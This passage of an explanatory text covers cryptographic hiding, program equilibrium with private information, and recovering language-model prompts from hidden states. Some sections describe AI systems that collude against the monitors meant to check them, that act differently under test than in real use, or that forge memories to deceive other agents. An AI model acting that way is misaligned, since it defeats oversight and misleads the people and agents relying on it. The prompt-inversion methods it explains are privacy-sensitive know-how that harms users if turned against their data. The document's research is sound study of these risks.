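These figures measure how closely the model matches people's judgments, not how often people are right about what someone has seen. The agents were drawings that moved sensibly, and the analysis of the first experiment left out five scenarios that didn't fit a rational agent. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may expect others to plan efficiently even in situations where they don't. In those situations, an observer whose judgments matched the model's exactly would draw the wrong conclusions.

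## When the observation is determined but cannot be computed

An outsider can recover the pump program's test results from its repair budgets because each budget fits only one belief and the arithmetic is easy to reverse. The first condition doesn't guarantee the second, because an injective procedure, which never gives the same output for two different inputs, can still be infeasible to reverse.

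### One-way functions

Let f be a function that is easy to compute, and suppose someone picks an input x at random and reveals only f(x). The function is one-way if every efficient program has a negligible chance of finding x or any other input that gives the same output. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

A standard candidate is modular exponentiation, raising a fixed number to a power and keeping the remainder after dividing by another number. Suppose a meter takes a reading x from 1 to 16 and publishes the remainder when 3^x is divided by 17.

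| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 3 | 9 | 10 | 13 | 5 | 15 | 11 | 16 | 14 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 6 | 1 |

No number appears twice in the second row, so the procedure is injective. If all readings are equally likely, the published number carries all 4 bits of the reading.

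For a reading of 13, the meter can use repeated squaring instead of multiplying by 3 over and over. The squarings give remainders of 9 for 3², 13 for 3⁴ and 16 for 3⁸. Since 13 = 8 + 4 + 1, the meter computes 16 × 13 × 3 = 624 and publishes the remainder, 12. This takes three squarings and two multiplications.

An observer who sees 12 has to work backward to find the reading. The numbers next to 12 in the table are 4 and 2, so a nearly correct guess gives no hint that it is close. With 16 possible readings, the observer can try them all. If the meter uses a well-chosen prime of 2,048 bits (about 617 digits) instead of 17, it still needs at most about 4,000 multiplications, which take a fraction of a second. The observer now has about 2^2048 possible readings to consider. There are better methods than trying each one, but no publicly known method would finish in a feasible time on an ordinary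 computer.

The output still contains all the information in the reading, because entropy and mutual information measure what someone with unlimited computing power could learn. The observer's remaining uncertainty is logical, like Cleo's about her digit of pi, except that here the hard part is working backwards from the output to the reading.

A one-way function can still reveal part of its input. If the observer raises 12 to the 8th power and divides by 17, the remainder is 16. Even readings always give 1 and odd readings give 16, so the reading is odd. A similar test works for the large prime, and it would be enough for someone like Ben, who only needs to know whether a number is even. Cryptographers call a bit hard-core if it is easy to compute from the input but nobody can efficiently guess it from the output noticeably better than by tossing a coin. Whether the meter's reading is in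 the upper or lower half of its range is a hard-core bit if finding the whole reading is infeasible.

### Publishing a hash of an observation

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, such as 256 bits for SHA3-256. Anyone with the data can compute its hash almost instantly, but there is no known feasible way to work back from a hash to the data or to find two inputs with the same hash. An agent can therefore publish a hash of what it saw, called a commitment, and reveal the observation later. Anyone can then hash the observation and check that the two strings match.

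Arbesman's *Timestamping Science and Magical Text* describes how scientists once used anagrams for this purpose. Newton established his priority on parts of calculus by listing how often each letter occurred in a Latin sentence. Galileo scrambled a sentence about the shape of Saturn, but Kepler rearranged the letters into a sentence saying that Mars has two moons. The anagram fitted both sentences, so it couldn't prove which one Galileo had written.

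How well a hash hides an observation depends on how many observations are plausible. If there are 2²⁰ of them, or about a million, an observer can hash each one and look for a match, which takes a laptop about a second. If the observation is 128 random bits, almost certainly only one possibility fits the hash, but a billion machines that each tried a trillion possibilities a second would need about 11 billion years to try them all. For 256 random bits they would need about 4 × 10⁴⁸ years. (At that length a second observation may share the hash by chance, but nobody could find that one either.)

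A long observation can be easy to guess. In late November 2026, someone who knew about an unpublished Anthropic paper posted a hash of its title. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by thezvi, identifies this person as Charles Hoskinson, while The Block's *Cryptographer says forthcoming Anthropic result does not appear to affect Bitcoin* (2026) names Nadim Kobeissi. By the next morning, a security researcher had found a title that matched, and The Block repeated the calculation and got the same hash. *Anthropic makalesi kripto dünyasını ikiye böldü* cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as saying that the researcher guessed the title with the help of AI models. Sixteen words drawn at random from a list of 10,000 would have about 213 bits of entropy, which is far too many combinations to search. The title also had sixteen words, but there were far fewer plausible candidates because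 the words had to make sense together and describe a result that people were already speculating about.

Random padding would have protected it. Suppose the agent draws 128 random bits, attaches them to its observation and publishes the hash of the two together. An observer who guesses the observation correctly can no longer confirm the guess without also guessing the padding. Even with only a million plausible observations, there are about 2¹⁴⁸ combinations to try. To open the commitment, the agent reveals both the observation and the padding.

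The agent has to keep the padding secret until then, because anyone who had it could go back to trying a million observations. The padding must also be truly random, unlike the visitor badge numbers that Ben could compute from the date.

With 128 bits of padding, the hash still determines the observation, which stays hidden only because the search would take too long. With 256 bits, each of the million observations has about a 63% chance of matching the hash with at least one choice of padding. Someone with unlimited computing power would then be left with more than 600,000 candidates, so most of the information really would be missing.

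### Kerckhoffs's principle

In the nineteenth century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Claude Shannon later restated this as "the enemy knows the system". Here, the cipher is the decision procedure, and the key and the message are inputs. Engineers assume the adversary knows the procedure and make security depend on the key.

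Keeping a key secret is more practical than keeping a procedure secret. Every device of a given model contains the same procedure, so an adversary needs to capture only one device to learn it, and replacing it means changing every device. Each user can have a different key and can change it quickly. The same reasoning applies to any agent whose code or weights are public. Anyone with a copy has access to a password written into them, but not to one that the agent receives when it starts.

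A cipher can meet Kerckhoffs's standard in two ways. If the key is random, as long as the message and used only once, every message of that length fits the encrypted text under some key. The encrypted text carries no information about which of them was sent, so no amount of computing helps. Most ciphers instead use a short key for a long message. If an observer tried all 2¹²⁸ possible keys on an encrypted page of English, almost certainly only one would give a readable page. The encrypted text therefore determines the message, which is safe only because trying the keys would take too long.

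### What the difficulty rests on

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. If they do, P differs from NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve efficiently, and NP is the class whose "yes" answers a program can efficiently check when given a proposed proof.

Suppose that P equals NP and that an observer has the output of a known function on a 128-bit input. The observer asks whether any input beginning with 0 gives this output. A proposed input can be checked by running the function, so the question is in NP, and by assumption an efficient program can answer it. If the answer is yes, the observer sets the first bit to 0, and otherwise to 1. Repeating this for each remaining bit produces an input that gives the output after 128 questions. The same method works for every function that is easy to compute, so no function would be one-way.

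P versus NP was still unsolved at the end of November 2026, as analysts quoted by The Block pointed out. A proof that P and NP differ wouldn't be enough to show that one-way functions exist, because NP problems might be hard only in rare cases, and a one-way function has to be hard to invert on typical inputs. A proof that they are equal might not break cryptography in practice. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*, notes that the consequences would depend on how efficiently the problems could be solved. A method that took n¹⁰⁰ steps would count as efficient in theory, but for a 128-bit input it would need 2⁷⁰⁰ steps, far more than the 2¹²⁸ needed to try every input.

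Working systems depend on narrower assumptions about particular problems, and these assumptions can weaken. For example, a large quantum computer could invert modular exponentiation, which Diffie-Hellman key exchange relies on. The US standards agency, NIST, will therefore deprecate Diffie-Hellman after 2030 and disallow it after 2035, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026).

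Two of the replacement standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. These lattices are structured, with a regular pattern that makes keys shorter. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an internal Claude model, that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. Its running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than exponentially.

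The algorithm did not break either standard. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, found that at the sizes in use it needs far more computing than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves impractical (MeriTalk, *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*). Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest versions (IT-Administrator, *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*, 2026). The new attack gains its advantage when the lattice's blocks grow, but the two standards keep the block size at 256 and add more blocks to increase security. On December 3, NIST reaffirmed its confidence in its standards (Biometric Update, *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*).

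Still, the panel expects the attack to improve, and Anthropic said in a statement that thezvi quotes that the result lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices. Three companion papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. Separately, US agencies announced on December 2 that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies did not name the systems and saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

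An observation that is only hard to compute may not stay hidden. Someone can store encrypted data now and wait for a better algorithm or machine, a tactic known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Waiting wouldn't help an observer who had only the encrypted text if the key was random, used once and then destroyed.

### Proving something about a hidden input

The same kind of difficulty lets an agent prove statements about an observation without revealing it. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true, and the other learns nothing else.

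Suppose the meter has published 12, and its owner wants to convince an inspector that they know the reading that produced it, which is 13. With numbers this small, the inspector could look up the reading in the table, but the same steps work with a large prime.

1. The owner picks a random number k from 1 to 16, say 6, and sends the remainder of 3^k, which is 15.
2. The inspector tosses a coin.
3. On heads, the owner reveals k, and the inspector checks that 3⁶ gives 15. On tails, the owner reveals k + 13, less 16 if the total is above 16. Here that is 19 − 16 = 3. The inspector checks that 3³ and 15 × 12 leave the same remainder, and both leave 10.

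An owner who could answer either way would have both numbers, 6 and 3, and could get the reading by subtracting 6 from 3 and adding 16, which gives 13. Someone who doesn't know the reading can therefore prepare for only one result of the toss, and fails half the time. Over 20 rounds with a fresh k each time, the chance of passing every round is about one in a million.

The inspector learns nothing about the reading, because the number revealed in step 3 is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 16. The inspector could also write convincing records alone by choosing the toss and the final number first, then working out the opening number. For tails and 3, the opening number has to give 10 when multiplied by 12, so it is 15. Such records have the same probabilities as real ones. As with running a copy of an agent, people can't learn about a private input from a record they could produce from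 what they already know. The real exchange is convincing only because the owner had to send 15 before the coin was tossed.

If one-way functions exist, similar proofs are possible for any known procedure. The prover treats each step of the computation as an equation, commits to all the intermediate values, and shows through random checks that the equations hold.

The usefulness of such a proof depends on the statement it proves. Ben would learn nothing from a proof that some badge number opens his lock, since he already knows that even numbers exist. A proof that the lock opens for the number committed to this morning would show him only that this number is even. It wouldn't show that the number was really on the badge, because an agent can commit to an observation it made up.

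### The cost for a neural network

In November 2026, Anthropic and its collaborators released FlashProve, which proves that a particular language model produced a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives figures for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. One H100 graphics processor proves about 110 tokens a second. Proving takes about 72 times as much processor time as ordinary use of the model, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

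FlashProve hides the weights, while the person checking the proof has the prompt and the reply. An agent with a public procedure and a private observation needs to hide the prompt instead of the weights. In principle this shouldn't take much more computation, since the prompt and the weights are both numbers that a prover can commit to. FlashProve is also limited to contexts of 1,024 tokens and to a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and makes no random draws.

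*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proofs for longer texts. Proving 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and cost about 6.4 cents. But these proofs are not zero-knowledge, and they cover a whole-number version of the model. This version and the original had the same most likely next token at only 86.3% of positions in a test text.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) comes closer to what such an agent needs. It describes a system designed to hide prompts and reasoning as well as weights, but Song has not yet completed the argument that this version of the system is zero-knowledge. One proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds of GPU time.

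## Disclosing private information between agents that can read each other's programs

A zero-knowledge proof lets an agent establish one fact about its observation and hide the rest. Sometimes two agents would both do better if they shared everything they knew, as long as neither could use what it learned against the other. Game theorists have studied when such sharing is possible between players who can read each other's decision procedures.

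### Program games

Two strangers each choose between taking $1 for themselves and giving the other $3. Each player gets $1 more by taking, whatever the other does, so if both care only about their own money, both take and end up with $1 instead of $3. This is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which giving is cooperating and taking is defecting.

In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other program's code and then chooses for the player. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets $3. A player who submits anything else will face a program that defects, and will get at most $1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the two programs form what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium.

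In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, who studies such games at Carnegie Mellon University, traces the idea to around 1984 and says people have rediscovered it about three times since. All the early papers found this same program. Its weakness is that an extra space in one player's code makes both programs defect.

A simulation-based program cooperates outright with a small probability. Otherwise, it runs the other program and copies its action, so it can cooperate with programs whose code differs from its own. A proof-based program cooperates only if it finds a proof, within some length limit, that the other program will cooperate with it. It too can cooperate with programs written differently, and no other program can exploit it.

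These results assume that the players have no private information, so once they have read each other's programs, neither has anything left to learn about the other.

### Two countries and a secret weak point

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) describe *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* as the first study of program equilibrium under private information. Their main example is a dispute between two countries, which this section presents with invented numbers.

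Country A and Country B both claim a territory worth 100 points. A proposes a division, and if B rejects it, they go to war. The winner takes the whole territory, and each side loses 10 points by fighting. B has a 70% chance of winning if its army is strong and a 30% chance if its army is weak. B knows whether its army is strong, while A thinks there is a 60% chance that it is.

A strong B expects 70 − 10 = 60 points from war, and a weak B expects 20. If A offers 60, B accepts either way and A keeps 40. If A offers 20, only a weak B accepts. B is weak with probability 40%, in which case A keeps 80. Otherwise A fights a strong B and expects 30 − 10 = 20, so offering 20 gives A an average of 44. A therefore offers 20, and if B is strong, they fight a war that destroys 20 points.

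The earlier version of the paper, DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), gives the general condition. A makes the low offer if its probability that B is strong is below

d / (d + c)

where d is the difference between a strong and a weak B's chances of winning, and c is the total cost of war as a share of the territory's value. Here that is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or two thirds.

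Reading B's decision procedure wouldn't help A, because B accepts any offer at least as good as war, whatever its army is like.

B could let A's inspectors in. If the army were B's only secret, a strong B would lose nothing by doing so, and A would offer it 60 and avoid the war. A could then take a refusal as a sign of weakness. Economists call this unraveling, and in many games it reveals all the private information without a bargain.

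But B also has a weak point, which is equally likely to be in either of two places. If A made a sneak attack on the right place, A would gain 10 points and B would lose 30, but A would lose 20 if it attacked the wrong place. A would lose 5 points on average by guessing, so it doesn't attack. Inspectors who assessed the army would also find the weak point. A would then offer a strong B 60 points and attack anyway, leaving B with 30. B does better by keeping the inspectors out and fighting.

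The countries can avoid this if B makes its disclosure conditional. B admits the inspectors only if A has committed to divide the territory according to each side's chance of winning and not to exploit the weak point. A strong B then gets 70 points instead of 60, and A gets 30 instead of 20. A's expected score across both kinds of army rises from 44 to 46 points.

B needs the condition only because it can't show its army without showing its weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton think AI systems may often have the same problem. If a neural network has no cleanly separated modules, its owner may have to reveal all its parameters to prove one thing about it, and some of those parameters might help an opponent.

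Private information can also leave agents worse off without any such vulnerability. In another example from the same paper, two firms bid for a contract, the higher bid wins, and both firms pay what they bid. Each firm's value for the contract is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm reveals its value and each bids half the square of it. A firm with a value of 0.6 bids 0.18 and wins 60% of the time, for an average gain of 0.36 − 0.18 = 0.18. If both firms disclosed their values, the one with the lower value could bid nothing and the other a token amount. The firm with a value of 0.6 would still win 60% of the time but pay almost nothing, so its average gain would nearly double.

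### The theorem and its proof

Which outcomes can players reach this way? DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that meet two conditions.

- The payoffs must be feasible, meaning that some rule for choosing everyone's actions produces them. The rule may use all the players' types and a shared random signal.
- They must be interim individually rational. Each type of each player must get at least as much as it could secure for itself if all the others punished it as hard as they could without telling it their types.

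The treaty between the countries meets both conditions. For instance, the worst B can do to A is reject every offer, which leads to war. A war is worth 36 points to A on average, less than the 46 A gets from the treaty.

Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, proved a similar result for players who can make conditional commitments but cannot prove what type they are. In that setting, the payoffs must also be incentive compatible, meaning that no type would gain by pretending to be another. The treaty does not meet this requirement, since a weak B would get 30 points by telling the truth and 70 by claiming to be strong. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop the requirement because players in their model can insist on proof.

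This matters most in bargaining problems where incentive compatibility rules out every fully efficient outcome. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem describes such a case, in which a buyer and a seller each privately know what an object is worth to them and sometimes fail to trade even though the buyer values it more.

To prove that every payoff meeting the two conditions is attainable, DiGiovanni and Clifton construct for each player a commitment device whose behavior depends on the devices the other players submitted.

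1. It discloses its owner's type to every player who submitted the prescribed device, and to nobody else.
2. If all the players submitted the prescribed devices, it plays its part in the agreed outcome. Otherwise it joins in punishing whoever didn't.

If one player submits a different device, the others still disclose their types to each other, but the deviator doesn't learn them. The others can therefore coordinate the harshest punishment, and by the theorem's second condition, the deviator gets no more than it would have from the agreed outcome. Since no player gains by deviating, the devices form an equilibrium.

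Keeping types secret from the deviator is essential. An earlier proposal by Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes used devices that disclosed their owners' types unconditionally. A deviator could exploit what it learned while the others tried to punish it, so those devices support fewer outcomes.

### A version with programs

The devices in the proof have the same weakness as Tennenholtz's program, because each accepts only the exact devices it was written to recognise. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also describe a program that simulates the other players' programs to check whether they would disclose their types and play their parts. If so, it does the same, and otherwise it punishes. It normally discloses its owner's type only to players whose programs disclose theirs in return.

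Each program runs the others, which run it in turn. To keep the calls from going on forever, the programs have a small probability ε at each level of simulation of cooperating without running the others. If each program made its random draws independently, calls in a game with three or more players could multiply faster than they ended. The programs therefore take their draws from a shared signal, so that all those at one level stop together. The signal doesn't indicate which level a program is on. Otherwise, a program could cooperate in simulations and defect in the real game.

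The cost is that a deviator will occasionally meet a program that cooperates without checking. The most a deviator can gain on average is

u × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1)

where u is the largest payoff in the game. If ε is 1%, this is about 2% of u. The program also has a small chance of punishing a partner that would have cooperated.

These simulations work only if the programs run on their owners' real private information. But if a program contains this information, anyone who reads the code may be able to read the information too, without giving anything in return. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge this problem and suggest that players might keep the code for their strategy separate from the code that holds their private information.

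### Sending copies to negotiate

They also suggest a way for AI agents to inspect each other more fully. Each agent puts a copy of itself into a secure box, where the copies can read each other's complete code but can't act on the outside world. The copies work out which actions and disclosures the agents' commitment devices call for, and report only those. If a copy tries to send out something that another agent's device withholds, the box deletes its contents.

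The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes something similar for AGIs, with the copies sending back only the private information needed to reach a bargain. In the example of the countries, B's copy would let A's copy see both the army and the weak point. A's copy would report "strong", and the countries would divide the territory 70 to 30. A itself would never learn where the weak point was, so it wouldn't have to promise not to attack it.

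All this assumes that disclosures are truthful. In the model, a player may stay silent, but whatever it discloses must be consistent with its real type. This assumption nearly holds when inspectors can count the tanks in B's army. But two copies in a box can inspect only data, which an agent can edit before handing it over.

B might send a copy that runs different code from its own, or one that has the right code but false memories. Suppose B is weak but gives its copy forged records of a strong army. A's copy would find nothing wrong with B's code, since B does intend to keep the treaty, and would report "strong". B would then get 70 points instead of 30.

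False memories are probably harder to detect than false code. If many agents run on the same published weights, anyone can check a copy's weights against the published file, but an agent's private memories have no published version to check against. A hash that B published earlier wouldn't help if the records were already false when B published it. If every type can freely forge every other type's records, disclosure proves nothing, and the players are back in Forges's setting, where the treaty is impossible.

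Readers asked how an agent could tell whether it had received a true copy of another agent's code or a fake. The researchers behind the proposal agreed that the problem was important and that ignoring it could lead people to overstate the case for optimism. They knew of no paper on such games that really discussed how an agent could get enough evidence that the code was real. They had assumed that AGIs might solve the problem in ways people can't foresee, but accepted that AGIs might equally find unforeseen ways to deceive each other.

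A trusted third party could help by running both agents on its own servers and vouching for their code and stored memories, but DiGiovanni and Clifton designed their scheme for agents without one. A third party could also vouch only for what happened on its own servers. An agent might keep a modified, more powerful copy elsewhere, or might have recorded false observations before it arrived.

### Limits on computation and coordination

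Even honest agents might be unable to disclose the private information that matters. The Center on Long-Term Risk concedes that a complex AGI civilisation's willingness to fight might depend on too many factors for a short description to capture. The other side could then learn it only by running computationally intensive simulations of what the civilisation would do in many situations. It might also be hard to verify that the disclosed information is genuine.

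Early AGIs might also be able to start a destructive conflict before they can examine each other's workings. An agent that stopped to build a more transparent successor might fall behind its rivals.

DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems of the time had the transparency and ability to commit that their theorem assumes. They also doubted that separately trained neural networks would understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated in advance. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also says that revealing source code may be impractical for agents and that their ways of making commitments may be incompatible.

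Center on Long-Term Risk argues that agents capable of conditional disclosure and commitment always have an efficient equilibrium available, so any failure to disclose conditionally must come from an inability to do so. This seems too strong, because the theorem shows that an efficient equilibrium exists, but not that the players will find it. A and B might both want a treaty and still commit in advance to different ones, with B refusing to accept less than 70 points and A refusing to give more than 65. Center on Long-Term Risk itself lists such incompatible commitments as a separate cause of conflict, which better disclosure would not remove.

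### When the program is only partly visible

A and B knew each other's procedures but not each other's types. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which there are no private types but each player has only partial information about the other's program. In practice, someone may be able to question an AI system without seeing its weights, or may know only which company made it.

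One could call the unknown program a type, as Harsanyi did with unknown payoffs. The difference is that players choose their programs, which they can't do with types, and they choose knowing how much the other side will see.

A transparency map describes what a player's opponent sees. It takes the player's submitted program and returns a belief, which is a probability for each program the player might have submitted. The opponent's program receives this belief instead of the code. If the map always gives 100% to the true program, the players are in an ordinary program game. If it returns the same belief whatever the player submits, it reveals nothing about the program.

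Each program in this model has a caution level. The program adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with if it were sure of facing them, and cooperates if the total reaches that level. Suppose the map gives a probability of 0.7 to a proof-based opponent that the program would cooperate with, and 0.3 to an opponent that always defects. The program will cooperate if its caution level is 0.6 but not if it is 0.8.

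Partial information about an opponent's program isn't always enough to change the outcome. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player wants on the input it will receive. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the outcomes of equilibria without random choices are then exactly those of the original game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players defect. In their example, an opponent has seen a program's answers only on certain test inputs, so the program's owner can change what the program does on every other input without the opponent noticing. Tests can therefore deter bad behaviour only if the program can't distinguish them from real use.

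Duclaux and colleagues then ran experiments on a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1. Players could choose from eight programs, including one that always cooperates, one that always defects and a proof-based one. The researchers measured transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's program that the map removes. They calculated the equilibria for each level of transparency and caution. They also simulated populations in which programs that scored above the average became more common.

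With full transparency, mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but every simulated population ended up cooperating fully. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player chose the proof-based program with probability at least 1/9. Defectors could have invaded a population in which everyone always cooperated.

Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. At a caution level of 0.8, with maps based on how similarly the programs behave, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Less cautious programs cooperated at lower transparency. At a caution level of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for these maps and 0.07 for maps based on how similar the programs' code is. At a caution level of 1, full cooperation required full transparency. Below the thresholds, populations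 settled on mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges of low transparency, where they cycled.

Greater transparency isn't necessarily good for everyone else. Duclaux and colleagues use cooperation in this game to model collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check or report on each other. The thresholds would give a designer who wants to prevent collusion a reason to limit what the systems can learn about each other's programs.

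The exact thresholds probably wouldn't carry over to real systems. They come from eight short programs playing one game, and a few outcomes depend on an assumed answer to an unsolved problem about the length of mathematical proofs. If that assumption is wrong, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but not at a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues expect the same general pattern in advanced language models but have not tested it. Two copies of one language model would share the same weights, so in that respect they would start close to full transparency.

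## Recovering a language model's prompt when its weights are known

Anyone who downloads an open-weight language model has its whole decision procedure, but not the prompts that other people give it. (Here "prompt" means the context, or whatever part of it someone wants to recover.) An investigator who has the weights and obtains something the same model produced for a stranger may be able to recover the stranger's prompt. Whether they can depends mostly on what they obtained, because a model computes many numbers in producing a reply, and the reply contains very little of that information.

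A model calculates a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token in its context and revises that list layer by layer. In the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, each list has 768 numbers. The model multiplies the last token's final hidden state by a fixed table of weights to get the logits. An investigator might see the hidden states, the logits, or only the text.

### Different prompts lead to different states

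*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard models, with probability 1, any two different prompts within the model's maximum length give different final states for the last token. The function from prompts to final states is therefore injective, even though some steps of the calculation lose information. For example, one common step subtracts the average from each list of numbers, so two lists that differ only by a constant come out the same.

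A toy model shows the idea of the proof. Suppose the model has a single weight w, and its final state is w for one prompt and w² for another. The two states are equal only if w is 0 or 1. A weight drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being exactly 0 or 1.

A real model has millions or billions of weights, but it still consists of smooth operations such as multiplication, division and exponentials. The squared distance between two prompts' final states is therefore a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different final states. For prompts that first differ at an early token, for example, the chosen weights make the last position attend almost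 entirely to that token. Random starting weights therefore give the two prompts different final states with probability 1. There are only finitely many prompts up to the maximum length, so the same is true of all pairs at once.

Training then changes the weights, and the proof has to show that it doesn't move them onto a collision. Each training step stretches and bends the space of possible weights, but apart from a set of starting points with no volume, it can't flatten a region that has volume into a sheet that has none. So the chance of a collision is still zero after any fixed number of steps.

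Someone could still build a model with collisions on purpose, for instance by giving two tokens identical starting numbers. To look for accidental collisions, Nikolaou and colleagues compared the final states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none in any of the models they tested. They then took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, extended each one with every token in the vocabulary in turn, and again found no collisions. These tests cover a tiny share of all possible prompts, but the results agree with the theorem.

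### Working back from the states at every position

The theorem guarantees that only one prompt fits a given state, but it doesn't provide a way to find that prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues find it with an algorithm called SipIt, which needs the state at every position. SipIt relies on these models processing text from left to right, so that the state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point.

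Suppose a model's vocabulary is a, b and c, a stranger's prompt is "a b", and each state is a single number. The investigator has the states, 0.7 and 0.2. They run the model on each possible first token and get 0.7 for a, 0.4 for b and 0.9 for c, so the first token is a. They then run it on "a a", "a b" and "a c" and get 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, so the second token is b.

This takes at most six runs. For a prompt of 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, it takes at most about a million runs, although there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of that length. SipIt usually needs far fewer, because it calculates which changes to a guessed token would bring the state closer to the observed one and tries the most promising tokens first. It recovered every token of 100 prompts of this length, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked, but took more than an hour per prompt.

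The investigator learns from SipIt's runs only by comparing them with states from the stranger's own session. Such states can leave the stranger's computer when, for example, several machines each run a few layers of one model and pass the states along. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that a system that stores or transmits these states is in effect handling the user's text.

If the investigator has only the last state, 0.2, they can't use SipIt, because they have no separate state for checking the first token. They could try all nine two-token prompts, but there are far too many 20-token prompts to try. The last state still determines the prompt, just as the output of an injective one-way function determines its input. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for this case to future work.

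Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a slower method that also uses the states at every position. For each token, it adjusts a list of numbers until the model's state matches the observed one, then finds the real token nearest to that list. At its best setting, it recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token prompts to GPT-2, while SipIt recovered all 100 they gave it. The slower method's errors were mostly short, common words.

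Słowikowski and Majewski also found that the investigator can tell when a recovery has gone wrong without seeing the original prompt. A wrong token makes the states from that point on differ from the observed ones. By the end of the prompt, the total difference is about ten billion times larger than for a correct recovery.

### What rounding does

The theorem treats weights and states as exact real numbers, but computers round them. Suppose the numbers in a layer run from −8 to 8, and two prompts give states that differ in only one place, with 2.3 in one and 2.6 in the other. Rounding to 8 bits puts the possible values about 0.06 apart, so the two states remain different. Rounding to 4 bits puts them about 1.07 apart, and 2.3 and 2.6 both become 2.13. The two states are then identical, so it is impossible to tell from the state alone which of the two prompts produced it.

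von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, proved that rounding can't cause a collision if it moves every state by less than half the smallest distance between any two of them. In an experiment with prompts from film reviews and web pages, von Strauss stored the last-token states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, and rounded them. Rounding to 8 bits produced no collisions, while rounding to 4 bits gave 1,713 pairs of different prompts the same state, mostly in the deeper layers. The largest number in each layer set the spacing, so a few extreme values made the rounding coarser than it had to be. A more careful 4-bit method might cause fewer collisions.

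Rounding a model's weights interferes with recovery much less, because the result is a slightly different model that can still compute its states at high precision. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits. SipIt also recovered every ten-token prompt they tried on two models with 4-bit weights. The label "4-bit" alone therefore doesn't show whether a model's states would reveal a prompt, because it doesn't specify which numbers were rounded.

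### Searching for a prompt that fits the output

Users of a language model normally see its text, not its hidden states, and some services also give the probabilities of the most likely tokens. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) presents SODA, a search method for an investigator who has the weights and only this kind of output.

SODA can't test one token at a time, so it adjusts all the positions of the unknown prompt together. Each position starts as an equal blend of every token in the vocabulary. The model can process such a blend, because its first step turns each token into a list of numbers anyway, and lists of numbers can be averaged. SODA then repeats these steps:

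1. It runs the model on the blends and compares the result with the observed output.
2. It calculates how changing the proportions in each blend would reduce the difference, and changes them a little in that direction.
3. It pulls all the blends slightly back towards equal proportions.
4. It replaces each blend with its largest ingredient and runs the model on the resulting prompt. If the output matches, the search ends.

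It also periodically clears its record of recent changes, and at longer intervals it starts again from random blends in case it has got stuck. Without the pull towards equal proportions, the success rate in the main test dropped from 79.5% to 20.0%.

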